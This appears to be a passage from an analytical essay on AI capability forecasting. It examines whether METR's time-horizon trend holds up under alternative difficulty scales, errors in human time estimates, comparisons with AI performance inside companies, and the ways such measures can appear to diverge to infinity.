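A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may mean a large or small increase in difficulty. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems succeeded at it and used the data to determine how difficulty relates to human time.

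They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and elsewhere follows METR's straight line closely. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did. Most of this improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, whose time horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes.

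Even so, Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, in suitably chosen units, instead of its time horizon, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published ones (R² = 0.996). METR's method uses results from every task at once, so a flat stretch in one region has little effect on a system's overall position. METR's chart is therefore good evidence of a steady rise in ability on these tasks, though its labels in minutes are less reliable, particularly between 2 and 30 minutes.

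They add that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest task METR had when they wrote. Difficulty could again rise little between week-long and month-long tasks, and time horizons would then rise sharply without much improvement in the systems. Difficulty could also rise more steeply with task length, which would make the horizon appear to stall.

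Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analyst found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest people, which the analyst could not check.

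Moving from test tasks to ordinary work changes the figures far more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from Epoch's index with data OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which puts those horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

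The ratios are imprecise because they depend on converting index points to task lengths in a range where METR's older tasks gave unreliable results. An 80% threshold is also harsh on real requests. If more than a fifth of the jobs that researchers give an AI system are impossible as stated, no system can reach 80% at any task length. But conversion errors alone can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while work inside a company depends on context and other people's judgement. METR found that AI systems do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when an automatic test grades it.

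If real work lagged by a constant factor, both measures would grow at the same rate, and METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields at different absolute levels. Naam, however, argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time describes a certain kind of task and not AI capability in general.

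METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A success rate of zero gives no growth rate to extrapolate. Systems may have been improving quickly at this task without any of them reaching the level needed to score above zero.

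### How a measure can reach infinity

A change of scale can also create a singularity. Suppose a system makes 10 serious mistakes per 100 steps, and each year it makes one fewer per 100 steps. The average number of steps between mistakes is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This average follows a hyperbola with r = 2, even though the error rate falls in a straight line.

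If an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 0.69 divided by that chance. The horizon then grows exponentially if the failure rate falls by a constant percentage each year, and becomes infinite at a finite date if the rate falls in a straight line to zero. The assumption is too simple for METR's tasks, since it implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, whose measured value was 25. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty, as is also suggested by systems always succeeding at some tasks and always failing at others.

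Some forecasters expect time horizons to become infinite for a related reason. A system that could complete more than half of the tasks people can do, however long the tasks are, would have an infinite time horizon by definition, even if it were no more capable than a good team of people. On this view, the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially, and doubling times that get shorter are a natural way to represent that.

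The objection is that long tasks have many steps. If each step carries even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that the system can't repair, its 50% horizon stays at about 700 steps. The horizon therefore depends on whether the system can notice and fix its mistakes, as people do on projects that last for years. An infinite time horizon would then mean that the system repairs mistakes as fast as it makes them, and would have no connection with an intelligence explosion.

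### Conclusions that hold on any scale

Whether and when one system has passed another does not depend on the measure, as long as the measure ranks systems in the same order. The simple logistic ceiling therefore fails on every such scale, with Claude Opus 4.6 above it in minutes, logarithms and ability scores.

A sudden change of pace also survives a change of scale, provided the scale has no kink of its own at that level, but a gradual bend does not, because stretching the axis can straighten any smoothly rising curve. The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to around 2024 is therefore more robust than any claim that growth has been accelerating smoothly. METR's scale may have a kink there, since the leading systems were crossing its flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes at about that time. But the speed-up also appears in the mathematics index, which does not use human working time.

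A doubling time depends on how capability is measured. It stays the same if METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, but it changes if the measure is raised to a power. If the value of an AI system's work varies as the square root of its time horizon, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then the value doubles every 7.2 months, which is still exponential growth but at half the rate.

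The feedback exponent r depends even more on the measure. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, r is 1.15. If research output is proportional to the square root of that horizon, it reaches infinity on the same date, but its r is 1.30. If output instead rises with the logarithm of the horizon, steady exponential growth in METR's data corresponds to linear growth in research output, with an r of 0. Estimating r for AI research therefore requires a measure of research output, and nobody has established how output varies with the length of task an AI system can complete.
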